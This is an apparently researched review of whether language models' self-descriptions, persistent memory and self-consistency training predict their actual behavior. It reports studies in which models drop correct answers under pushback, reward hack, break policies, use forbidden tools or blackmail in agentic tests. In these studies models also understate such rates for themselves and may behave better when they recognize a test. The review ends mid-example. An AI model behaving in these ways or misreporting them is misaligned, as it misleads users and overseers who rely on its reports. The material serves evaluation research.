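# Do Persistent Memory and Self-Consistency Make AI Models' Self-Descriptions More Trustworthy?

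## What would make a model's self-description trustworthy, and why might memory or consistency help?

A self-description is a statement that an AI model makes about its own behavior, abilities, values or past actions. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce such statements fluently. Reliable self-descriptions would be useful to developers and users because nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet. Many models now also work as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, and some of them keep notes between sessions. These notes might make a model's self-descriptions better evidence of what it does, and so might training that rewards a model for acting as it said it would.

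In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models accurately describe how often they give in to pushback. When asked how often it would drop a correct answer because a user disagreed, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered 0%. The researchers also had it answer multiple-choice questions in academic subjects, with a user insisting that a different option was right, and counted how many correct answers it abandoned. It abandoned some, and more in some subjects than in others. Across the twelve models in the study, self-descriptions underestimated the rate of giving in by about eight percentage points on average. That gap is modest, but anyone who trusted the 0% would not have prepared for the problem.

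### Four kinds of self-description

The 0% is a forecast of behavior. Checking a forecast is simple, if tedious: put the model in the situation many times and count.

Checking an estimate of ability ("I can fix this bug", "I would get 80% of these right") requires a marked test instead of a count. Making the estimate also requires more from the model because, as Blandfort and Pawar point out, a model predicting its own score has to predict its answers and judge whether they are correct. It could predict every word of its answers and still be wrong about the score.

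Reports of past actions differ from predictions because the event has already happened. "I ran the tests and they passed" is true or false, and a log of the agent's commands will usually show which. The facts may even be in the text the model is working from, in which case a false report comes from misreading or misreporting them.

Statements of character or values, such as "I am cautious" or "I care about honesty", are the hardest to check, because somebody first has to decide which actions would count as cautious, and reasonable people will decide differently. Developers and agents often put such statements into a self-description file, a stored text about the agent's values, character and limits that the software loads at the start of each session. The agent therefore starts every session from the same description, whether or not that description is true.

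### Stability and accuracy

Stability is how much a self-description stays the same when someone repeats or rewords the question. Accuracy is how closely the description matches the model's separately measured behavior. People often confuse the two, perhaps because in everyday life a witness who keeps changing their story is usually a bad witness.

Suppose a model gives in to pushback 30% of the time, but answers "0%" all ten times it is asked how often it would. Its answers are perfectly consistent, and each is off by 30 percentage points. A second model also gives in 30% of the time, but its ten answers vary, with two each at 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. Their average is exactly right, and a single answer is off by only six points on average. An evaluator who measured only repeatability would trust the first model more, even though its answers are less accurate.

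An accurate self-description gets both the levels and the ordering of a model's behavior right. A model might give in on 10% of history questions and 50% of law questions, and predict 5% and 25%. Its levels are too low, but it correctly predicts that it gives in more often on law. Researchers usually measure accuracy about ordering with a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to +1 (predictions and behavior rise and fall together perfectly). A prediction of 0% for every subject gives no ordering, however often the model repeats it. Stability and accuracy can differ widely in practice. Blandfort and Pawar found that predictions were highly repeatable, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95 out of 1, while plain self-descriptions correlated with behavior at only +0.04.

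Stability is also easy to produce. Prestes (2026), in *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, put 21 questions about topics such as identity, memory and morality to five small models that had no memory of earlier answers, and collected ten answers per question from each model at each of three sampling temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Lowering it doesn't change what a model knows about itself, but it generally made the answers more alike, though not for every model on every measure. Prestes also had ten people rate 80 pairs of answers for consistency. Shared wording was a weak predictor of their ratings, and a program that looked for logical contradictions was a much better one. Two answers can use nearly the same words and disagree, so even a claim of stability depends on how stability was measured.

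### Where a model's information about itself can sit

Information about a model can be in its weights, its current context or an external store. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary use doesn't change them, so they hold no record of what the deployed model did last week. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, note that rewriting the weights is costly and can distort what the model had already learned. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including instructions, conversation, documents and tool results. It has a size limit, and a new session starts without the previous session's text. An external store is a file or database from which software copies material back into the context. If the store carries over into later sessions, it is called persistent memory.

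A stored record of a failure can affect the model's answer only if the system finds it and copies it into the context.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a memory system as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Managing means summarizing, merging duplicates, resolving contradictions and deleting. The agent chooses its next action based on its current input, its goals and what it reads from memory. The system then updates the memory based on the input, the action and the feedback that followed. Because later actions depend on this updated memory, one bad entry can cause errors in many later steps.

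For reading, many systems still follow a scheme from *Generative Agents* (2023), which gave the characters in a simulated town a running log of observations in plain language. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives the rule by which that system ranks memories:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency decays exponentially with time. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns. Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the current question, which software computes from numerical representations of the two texts. The system puts all three on a common scale before adding them. Now imagine two memories competing for a place in the context when a user asks "Do you give in to pushback?" One records an old case of giving in that the model rated as trivial: 0.2 for recency, 0.1 for importance, 0.9 for relevance, 1.2 in all. The other is a recent compliment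 on the model's firmness: 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, which makes 2.2. The compliment wins, although the failure bears more directly on the question. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the system's.)

Reflection is the step in which an agent writes down lessons or conclusions for later use. In *Generative Agents*, it starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. The agent generates questions about its recent experience, retrieves relevant memories, and writes a more general statement with pointers to those it cited. For instance, it might conclude that a character named Klaus is passionate about research from many entries about him working on a research project. The conclusion goes back into the log, where later reflections can build on it. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* traces the memory files of today's coding agents to the same principle, that an agent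 manages its own memory.

So a store can mix behavioral records with reflections. A behavioral record is a log or a set of measurements that the model did not compose, such as a list of commands with their results. A reflection is something the model wrote itself. If a model reads "I stand firm when users disagree" in an earlier reflection, that is another self-description, and its age doesn't make it more trustworthy. The pointers help because a skeptical reader can follow them to the underlying entries.

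### Three meanings of "self-consistency"

The word "self-consistency" is ambiguous because researchers use it for three different things. It can mean stability, where a model's repeated answers agree with each other. It can also mean word-action agreement, where what a model says it does in one context matches what it does in another. Since 2022 it has also been the name of a decoding method that samples several answers to a problem and keeps the most common one. That method is used to get better answers to problems in areas such as mathematics. It can be set aside here because a majority vote doesn't correct a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

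Agreement between a model's words and actions is much closer to what a user wants, but a model that says it never gives in to pressure, and sometimes does, can reach it by changing either its statement or its behavior. Self-consistency training, which rewards this agreement, may change either or both.

### The case for hope

The most straightforward argument for memory is that a record supplies facts that a fresh session lacks. Suppose the software logs every occasion on which a user disputed a correct answer. After a month the log has 40 entries, and in 12 of them the model gave in. A session without the log has only its training to go on and may well answer 0%. A session with the log in its context can divide 12 by 40 and answer 30%. That takes no insight into itself, only counting. (It does take a stable situation. If the developer has replaced the model in the meantime, the log describes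 its predecessor.)

Reflection could then condense thousands of entries into a few statements about when the agent fails, which pasting them all into the context cannot do. Training could also push a model to make its self-descriptions match its behavior, which ordinary training may never have done.

Memory helps agents complete tasks. Du reports that on one benchmark of linked tasks across several sessions, task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when an agent with active memory was replaced by one that relied only on a long context. But this result only measures task performance, and an agent that works better because it remembers where the files are can still describe its own habits poorly.

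The same survey also describes how memory can make that account worse. Each time a system compresses its history, it tends to drop rare details, and after several rounds only a generic, cleaned-up version of events remains. Du gives the example of a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly, which survives one summary but is gone by the third. Rare failures can be lost in the same way, even though they are what readers of a self-description most want to hear about.

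### The case for doubt, and the test it suggests

Psychology raises a deeper doubt. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people often cannot report what influenced their own choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

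Comparing people's explanations of their own judgments with outsiders' guesses is more telling than showing only that the explanations were wrong. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, which the 1977 article reports, women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five factors, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her on four qualities and then said how much each factor had influenced each judgment. Because different readers saw different versions of the file, the researchers could work out each factor's true influence. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, read a one-line description of each factor and guessed what its influence would be.

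| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with true influence |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers described how their own minds worked in much the same way as observers who had no evidence of how those minds worked. Both groups were very accurate about intelligence (.98 for the observers) and did badly on the other qualities. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both were applying common theories about what sways people, and were right whenever the theory happened to be right. They proposed a stricter standard for awareness, under which a report counts only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

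*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputed this, calling the review of earlier research selective and arguing that the similarity between subjects and observers is confounded as evidence. The objection has some merit. Two people can reach the same correct answer by different routes, so the readers might have had real access to their judgments of intelligence and still tied with the observers. A tie therefore neither proves self-access nor rules it out. The studies also concern why people did something, whereas a forecast about pushback concerns how often a model will do something. We therefore can't simply apply the human result to models, but we can still use the comparison with outsiders.

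When a model has persistent memory, a fair comparison between its self-descriptions and an observer's descriptions of it must give the observer the same memory. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a man who explains that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. His one advantage over an observer is that he can check whether his six worst enemies came. That advantage comes from private information, not from a view into his own mind, and he would lose it if he gave the observer a list of those enemies. Persistent memory gives a model the same kind of private information.

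The test is therefore whether the model predicts its own behavior better than an outside reader (a person or another model) with the same information. If it does, it may have privileged access, meaning a route to facts about itself that the reader lacks. It may also just be better at forecasting, so the reader should be of similar skill. If both predict equally well and their accuracy is high, the self-description is still worth trusting, but its accuracy comes from the record, and anyone who has the record could get the same answer without asking the model. If both are equally inaccurate, there is no reason to trust either.

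When no outside reader is available, an easier check is to ask the model the same question about capable AI agents in general and see whether asking about "you" produced a more accurate prediction. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often a capable AI assistant would give in to pushback, it answered 0%, as it had when asked about itself.

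## How well does a model's description of itself predict what it does?

Llama's answer of 0% comes from a study by Blandfort and Pawar that tried fifteen ways of predicting a model's behavior, only some of which involved asking the model. They ran nine behavioral tests on twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning (text a model writes for itself before answering) switched off and once with a low amount of it. Besides asking a model about itself, they asked the same questions about AI agents in general, or gave the same information to a different model.

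### The tests and the scoring

| Test | Behavior counted | What changes between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drops a correct answer when the user objects | Academic subject |
| Capability | Answers multiple-choice questions correctly | Academic subject |
| Reward hacking | Picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points | Academic subject |
| DiscrimEval | Treats applicants differently by demographic group | Type of decision and group |
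| MASK | Asserts something it does not believe | Topic and style of pressure |
| PropensityBench | Uses a forbidden tool under growing pressure | Task |
| τ² policy | Breaks an airline's rules for an insistent customer | Task |
| τ² transfer | Hands the customer over to a human | Task |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmails, leaks documents or lets someone die when its goal is under threat | Goal and threat |

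A condition is one version of the situation, such as one academic subject. Each condition has a rate, usually the share of attempts in which the model showed the behavior, and each prediction method produces an estimate of that rate. The main score is the correlation between estimates and rates, so it measures whether a method orders the conditions correctly, not whether its estimates are close to the actual rates. A method that gives the same estimate for every condition scores zero. The overall figures are averages over all usable pairings of a model with a test.

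The measured rates are uncertain too. The sycophancy test uses only 20 questions per subject, so a model that truly gives in 30% of the time could easily score 20% or 40%. Even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest achievable correlation, which they call the noise ceiling. They dropped pairings with a ceiling below about 0.71, where measurement error outweighs signal, and pairings where the model behaved identically in every condition.

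For eight of the nine tests, the researchers chose each method's settings on one part of the data and scored the method once on a held-out part. They used the ninth test, agentic misalignment, only for scoring. Before scoring any predictions on the held-out data, they wrote down thirteen expectations. Nine were correct, one was partly correct, and three were wrong.

### How much is there to know about one model?

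If every model gave in to pushback on the same subjects, a model could predict its own behavior perfectly just by knowing what models do. So the researchers first estimated how much of each behavior is specific to the model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between one model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. Suppose r_pool is 0.72 and c is 0.90. Dividing r_pool by c gives 0.80, so the correlation is 80% of the highest possible. Squaring 0.80 gives 0.64, the share of reliable variation in the model's rates that the other models' average explains. The remaining 0.36 is unexplained.

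The real share is only about 0.04 on Capability, because models find the same subjects hard. It is about 0.10 on reward hacking, 0.62 on PropensityBench and 0.97 on τ² policy. It was therefore nearly impossible for a model to predict its own Capability results better than an outsider could, while τ² policy left plenty of room to do so.

These shares are upper bounds, since a model may have stable quirks it cannot report. They also depend on which other models are in the pool. For example, adding a close relative of Llama would probably shrink Llama's share, even though Llama itself would be the same.

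### Llama and the user who disagrees

Llama's 0% on the sycophancy test came from the simplest method, in which the model is told the situation and the subject, then asked in how many out of 100 such cases it would change its answer. Llama gave the same number for every subject.

In a more generous test, the researchers showed Llama each actual test question together with the user's objection, asked it to predict what it would do, and averaged its predictions by subject. These averages correlated with Llama's behavior at +0.20. The other models' measured rates, also averaged by subject, correlated with Llama's behavior at +0.37, so they were a better guide to which subjects to worry about than Llama's own predictions.

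Some models did worse on this test than a flat denial, rating themselves firm on the subjects where they gave in most. Their answers contain information, but a reader would have to reverse them to use it, and would need measurements of the models' behavior to know to do so.

### Asking about "you" and asking about AI agents

Across all nine tests, the main results were as follows.

| Information given | Who answers, and about whom | Correlation with behavior |
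|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
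| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | No model answers; the rates are averaged | +0.53 |

More information helped, but even +0.24 is modest. It corresponds to about 6% of the variation in behavior and is typically less than a third of the noise ceiling.

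Asking about a generic agent worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. With the test questions in view, asking the model about itself scored 0.03 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher. The two may well be equally good, and any advantage of asking the model about itself is small.

One might object that the generic question was never truly generic. The descriptions still addressed the model as "you", so it could have imagined itself in the situation and reported the result as what agents in general do. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by rewriting the surrounding text in the third person. With the test questions in view, the correlation was then +0.37 for the question about the model and +0.38 for the question about agents in general. (These figures come from the six smaller models on five tests, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.)

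The +0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging many models' predictions, which cancels random errors and gives the average an advantage over any single model's prediction. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at +0.27 with that model's own behavior and at +0.25 with the behavior of other models. The 0.02 difference is what one would expect if models were describing a typical AI assistant in the first person. In the development data, this difference seemed to come mostly from two tests, PropensityBench and Capability, but that pattern disappeared in the held-out data (one of the three failed expectations).

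After the researchers accounted for other models' behavior, a model's predictions from the exact test questions still helped a little in predicting what it did, with a partial correlation of +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20). Plain self-descriptions added nothing detectable. The experiment can't show whether the extra signal comes from self-knowledge or from reading the questions carefully and noticing something that the other models' average misses.

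To test whether the models could predict their own behavior but misreported it when asked directly, the researchers used a survey technique designed for embarrassing topics. A model sees a list of behaviors and reports how many it would engage in, without identifying which ones. Comparing its counts for lists with and without the sensitive behavior gives an implied rate for that behavior. In a trial with the six smaller models on four tests, the implied rates had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behavior.

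Asking the model in which of two situations it was more likely to act worked better. The correlation rose to +0.22, nearly as high as with the exact test questions. Much of the gain came on tests such as PropensityBench, where direct questions produced flat denials. A model can say where it is more likely to act without saying that it would act in either situation.

### Reading its own record

In the condition closest to persistent memory, a model received its own measured rates on part of a test and had to predict its rates on the rest. For example, it might see how often it gave in on some subjects and then estimate its rate for law.

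The average correlation rose from +0.04 without the record to +0.19 with it, but the change varied widely across tests. The correlation rose from +0.03 to +0.38 on sycophancy and from +0.02 to +0.44 on reward hacking. The record didn't help on τ² transfer, and predictions were slightly worse with it on DiscrimEval. A record can help predict unseen cases only if the behavior follows a pattern that also holds in those cases.

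Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside reader with the same record, reached +0.28. The paired difference was 0.10, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.19. This alone doesn't show that the models lacked privileged access, because Claude Sonnet 4 may have been a better forecaster than many of them.

Blandfort and Pawar therefore ran a second experiment that held the reader fixed. Each of the six smaller models read its own record and the records of the other five, on five tests, and predicted the rates each record left out. If a model had private information about itself to combine with the numbers, it should have done better on its own record. The average correlation was +0.24 for a model's own record and +0.25 for another model's. Models gained no more than 0.02 on any single test from reading their own records. Telling a model whose record it was reading made no difference.

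This evidence, the most direct so far, only partly supports the idea that memory makes self-descriptions more trustworthy. A behavioral record improved predictions on several tests, but a different model could use the record equally well.

The experiment also gave the model better information about its past behavior than it would probably have in real use. The researchers measured the rates and gave them directly to the model, whereas an agent often has only its own notes. But the test was harder than real use in another way, because it always asked about conditions missing from the record, so the model couldn't simply count past cases. Blandfort and Pawar themselves suggest that a system able to search its own behavioral record could make accurate first-person statements without being able to look inward.

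### The flattering shift

Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general clearly changed the level of their answers, which correlations don't measure. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19). When they could see the exact test questions, the difference was 9 points. On Capability, where a high rate is good, models given only a description predicted scores 7 points higher for themselves, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever a question was about them. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the held-out results, so it deserves a little less weight than the ones they had planned.

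Part of the explanation may be that "Would you do this?" sounds like a request for a policy, while a question about agents in general sounds more like a request for an estimate. "I would not" is a reasonable statement of policy even from a model that sometimes does it. In the wording experiment, 72% of individual answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about a generic agent.

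The understatement also grew when the question made the behavior sound worse. Given a neutral description of the reward-hacking test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted on average that it would take the higher-scoring option 75% of the time. When told that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, it predicted 0%, even though the extra detail should have helped it make a more accurate prediction.

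Asking a model about agents in general does not reliably correct its underestimates of its own behavior. Given only a description, models underestimated their own rates by 19 points on average when asked about themselves and by 7 when asked about agents in general. The generic question had the smaller average because its errors went in both directions and partly canceled out. Ignoring direction, the typical error was 25 points for the self-question and 27 for the generic one. On reward hacking, answers to the generic question were 31 points too high, while answers to the self-question were only 2 points too low. On PropensityBench, both were far too low, by 35 points for the generic question and 42 for the self-question.

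Asking a model what agents in general would do is therefore more useful for checking its prediction about itself than for correcting it. If a model predicts 5% for itself and 30% for agents in general, its claim to be unusual needs evidence.

### Do stronger models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar compared frontier models with smaller ones on four tests that don't involve long agent tasks. The frontier models' self-descriptions scored 0.02 higher at predicting behavior, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. With the exact test questions in view, the frontier models scored +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32.

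The interval is wide, so the researchers couldn't show that any advantage was smaller than 0.05, as they had hoped to. This was another of their failed expectations. The data are compatible with an improvement of 0.1, which would be large next to a starting point of +0.04. Across all twelve entries, models that scored higher on academic questions also tended to describe themselves more accurately (r = +0.48), though with so few entries this could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

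The models mostly improved at predicting AI behavior in general, rather than their own in particular. Reasoning made item-by-item predictions more accurate for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it improved their generic-agent answers even more. The frontier models' predictions also fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as they fit the frontier models' own. A model that predicts AI behavior better is useful, whether or not it is predicting itself. But the experiment used little or no reasoning, so it doesn't show how well a model would do after thinking at length about its own tendencies.

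### Training a model on its own record

Training a model on its record also gives it that information, but in its weights instead of its context. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models. They used a behavior that differs a lot between the models, which is how much a model's endorsement of something depends on whether "yes" or "no" is the endorsing answer. A model that endorses a set of behaviors 70% of the time when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and 50% when "no" is, has a gap of 20 percentage points.

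Each training example showed the model a few questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer "yes". The correct response was the rate the researchers had measured for that model, such as 83. The researchers then tested the model on 40 categories of questions that they had left out of training.

| Model | Correlation before training | Correlation after training | Average change in the gap itself |
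|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | 0.04 |

These improvements are far larger than any the researchers got by asking. But the last column shows that training a model to describe its behavior also changed the behavior, so the description it learned could be out of date as soon as training finished. Suppose a model learns to say "30%" because that was its measured rate, and the same training lowers the rate to 20%. Its answer is then accurate only for the earlier model. Researchers could measure the new behavior and train again, but that may change the behavior again. Blandfort and Pawar describe this as a fixed-point problem, because the aim is a model whose behavior doesn't change when it learns to describe it. Gemma came close after one round. Llama's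 behavior changed most, and in their view its trained version partly described the model as it was before training.

The skill didn't generalize far either. On DiscrimEval, the accuracy of Gemma's self-descriptions rose by 0.41 after training. But predicting Gemma's behavior by averaging the other models' behavior also became more accurate, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more like them. Part of the gain therefore came from Gemma becoming easier to predict, which leaves about 0.29 that might be specific to Gemma. After the same subtraction, the other three models kept smaller gains of 0.07 to 0.14. Self-descriptions didn't improve consistently on Capability or sycophancy, and Gemma's sycophancy score fell from −0.11 to −0.34.

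The researchers also used a method from Binder and colleagues to train models to predict features of a single response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 46% to 74%, while the correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behavior barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. The researchers hypothesize that a model computes something about its next response while processing the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. They suggest that no single computation contains how often a model behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations, so training can only teach that rate as a fact. A study of the models' internal activity could test this hypothesis.

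A model can also learn facts about another model's behavior. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict behavior in experiments that altered the prompt. They trained each model on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. When trained on the other's data, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own.

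### Where the study is weakest

The evidence is most limited for long agent tasks, where models differ most. The τ² policy test, with its model-specific share of 0.97, has only seven conditions in the held-out data, and PropensityBench has ten. A correlation over seven points can vary widely by chance. Several frontier models never misbehaved on some of these tests, so there was no misbehavior to predict. On the agentic tests, "the exact test questions" included only the opening of the task, so a model may fail to predict its behavior twenty steps later because it is bad at predicting how the task will unfold, regardless of what it knows about itself.

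Agentic misalignment was also the one test where observing a model clearly worked better than the alternatives. The researchers had another model write new scenarios from a short description, then observed what the target model did in them. This method scored +0.56 at predicting behavior in the real test, compared with +0.19 for self-descriptions and +0.30 for other models' behavior. Across all nine tests, it scored only +0.14.

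All nine tests draw on public material, so models may have been trained on some of it. That should make self-prediction easier, which makes the weak results more convincing. A more serious problem is that models may recognize a test and behave better than usual. If a model says it would never blackmail anyone, and never does in the test, there is no way to tell from the study whether it is safe or recognized the test.

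### Do stated preferences predict behavior?

Some studies have found that a model's stated preferences predict what it does. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute asked five frontier models which of two entities has the more positive impact on the world, for every pair among 72 entities, and turned the answers into a ranking. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 asked which of two entities to donate to. The rankings by stated preference and by donation advice were almost identical, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

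These are far higher than anything in Blandfort and Pawar's results, but "Which does more good?" and "Which should I give to?" call for nearly the same judgment, so the result mainly shows that a model repeats its judgment in a new setting. More interestingly, models often declined to give donation advice, and all five declined more often for entities they had ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83), even though nobody had asked them to act on their preferences in this way.

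Models' stated preferences predicted their behavior less well when the behavior was less directly related to the statement. Slama and colleagues had models answer reading-comprehension questions for a user who promised to donate the prize money to a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no reliable difference. For one of the first two, accuracy rose from 88.9% with the least preferred recipients to 89.5% with the most preferred. Longer tasks with software tools showed no detectable effect, though the researchers warn that they had too few trials to find a small one. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task depends on who receives the donation, so the lack of an effect may not hold for every task.

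Slama and colleagues didn't use controls comparable to Blandfort and Pawar's. They had models rank the entities alphabetically, to check that the models could follow ranking instructions and that their preferences weren't arbitrary. They also measured reading accuracy without naming any recipient. Neither check shows whether a preference is specific to the model being tested. Testing that would require trying to predict one model's donation advice from another model's ranking, or from answers to a question about what AI assistants in general prefer.

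Those predictions would probably do well. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports mostly similar preferences across the models tested, such as favoring more lives saved over fewer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which had 20 models choose tasks and then perform them, also found shared tastes, including a preference for explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. This similarity matters to anyone who takes the correlation as evidence that a model knows itself, but not to someone who only wants to forecast the advice.

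In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, and the resulting rankings predicted further choices with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which winning would bring about an outcome they had ranked high or low. Other models judged the work without seeing which outcome was at stake. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The test could detect a difference, since work done under a prompt that simply stressed the need to perform well won 76.8% of the time. A model's choices can therefore be very consistent with one another without helping to predict how well it will work.

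*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' preferences inferred from standard one-off choices with those inferred from strategic games. The models put more weight on their partner's payoff and on the environment in the one-off choices than in the games, so, as with the flattering shift, they looked better when the question was about their values.

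Models' statements about their own character have predicted behavior no better. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire around habits language models actually have, such as refusing too much or adding unwanted disclaimers. This addresses the complaint that earlier studies used personality tests designed for people. The models' answers formed five reliable traits, but scores on those traits had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behavior. Verbosity was the main exception, at 0.40. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which also studied 25 models, turned questionnaire statements into matching scenarios and likewise found that models' answers to the statements predicted their behavior poorly.

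Researchers can also describe a model's values by studying its answers instead of asking it to describe itself. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) used nearly 44,000 questions that each set two values against each other, such as legal justice and sharing experience. They ranked each model's values based on which ones its answers expressed. The rankings predicted which value would win on questions they had held back, with accuracy ranging from 62% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88% for xAI's Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. In a small follow-up with longer conversations, they tested whether the rankings also predicted differences between models, which is closer to Blandfort and Pawar's controls. The rankings did so for some pairs of models but not others.

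## Do remembered successes and failures correct a model's estimate of its own ability?

Memory should be especially useful for estimates of ability, because an agent that attempts a task often finds out whether it succeeded. An agent that has failed half of its recent tasks should expect more failures. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models draw that conclusion on programming tasks. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

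### Overconfidence and discriminatory power

In the simplest of their three experiments, the researchers showed each model 1,140 Python tasks and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. They had the model write the code separately.

Overconfidence is the model's average stated chance of success minus the share of tasks it solves. If its stated chances average 80% and it solves 50% of the tasks, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

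Discriminatory power is a model's ability to give higher estimates to tasks it can do than to tasks it can't. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If we randomly pick one task the model solved and one it failed, AUROC is the chance that the model had given the solved task the higher estimate, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

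Overconfidence measures how far a model's estimates are too high overall, while AUROC measures whether they are higher for tasks it succeeds at than for tasks it fails. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) call these absolute and relative accuracy in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*.

Every model was overconfident, even though the instructions warned that wrongly predicting success would have severe consequences. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their confidence distinguished successes from failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better on either measure, except in the Claude family, where both improved with general ability.

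### Nine contracts

The second experiment gives the model experience by having it play a software contractor who receives nine offers in a row. Each contract describes one Python task, pays $1 for code that passes every test and costs $1 for code that fails. The model states its chance of success and accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the code and is told the result. If it declines, it earns nothing and never finds out whether it would have succeeded. All earlier offers, estimates, decisions, code and results stay in the context.

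To control the odds, the researchers collected 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. For GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the tasks that didn't fit these categories. They built one sequence for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks. Exactly half of the tasks at each place are therefore solvable, regardless of whether the earlier ones were.

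A model that accepts everything has an expected profit per contract of

0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × (−$1) = $0

Declining everything also earns nothing. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would accept the solvable half and decline the rest:

0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.50

The experiment can show whether a record improves a model's estimates, but it can't show that a model has privileged access, because every model could do the same tasks.

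### What experience changed

The clearest contrast was between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

| From the first contract to the ninth | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | Almost no change | Fell somewhat, still far too high |
| Share of contracts accepted | Almost no change | Fell to about half by the fifth contract |
| AUROC | Rose slightly | Did not improve |
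| Profit per contract | Stayed near zero | Rose |

Profits also rose greatly for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. AUROC rose a little for most models but fell for several of the smaller ones. Every model's average stated chance of success stayed above 50%.

The record may be partly responsible, since a model sees results only for contracts it accepts. A model that has learned to pick promising contracts will see itself succeed more than half the time. This explanation doesn't apply to a model that still accepts nearly every contract, because its context shows that it failed about half of them.

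The instructions also told each model that accepting a contract and failing meant it had been overconfident and should be more judicious. This advice was there from the first contract, so the results must have contributed something to the later caution. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have learned to be more cautious without the advice.

### Why higher profits are weak evidence

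Suppose a contractor considers 20 tasks, of which it can do ten, and gives these estimates (the numbers are invented):

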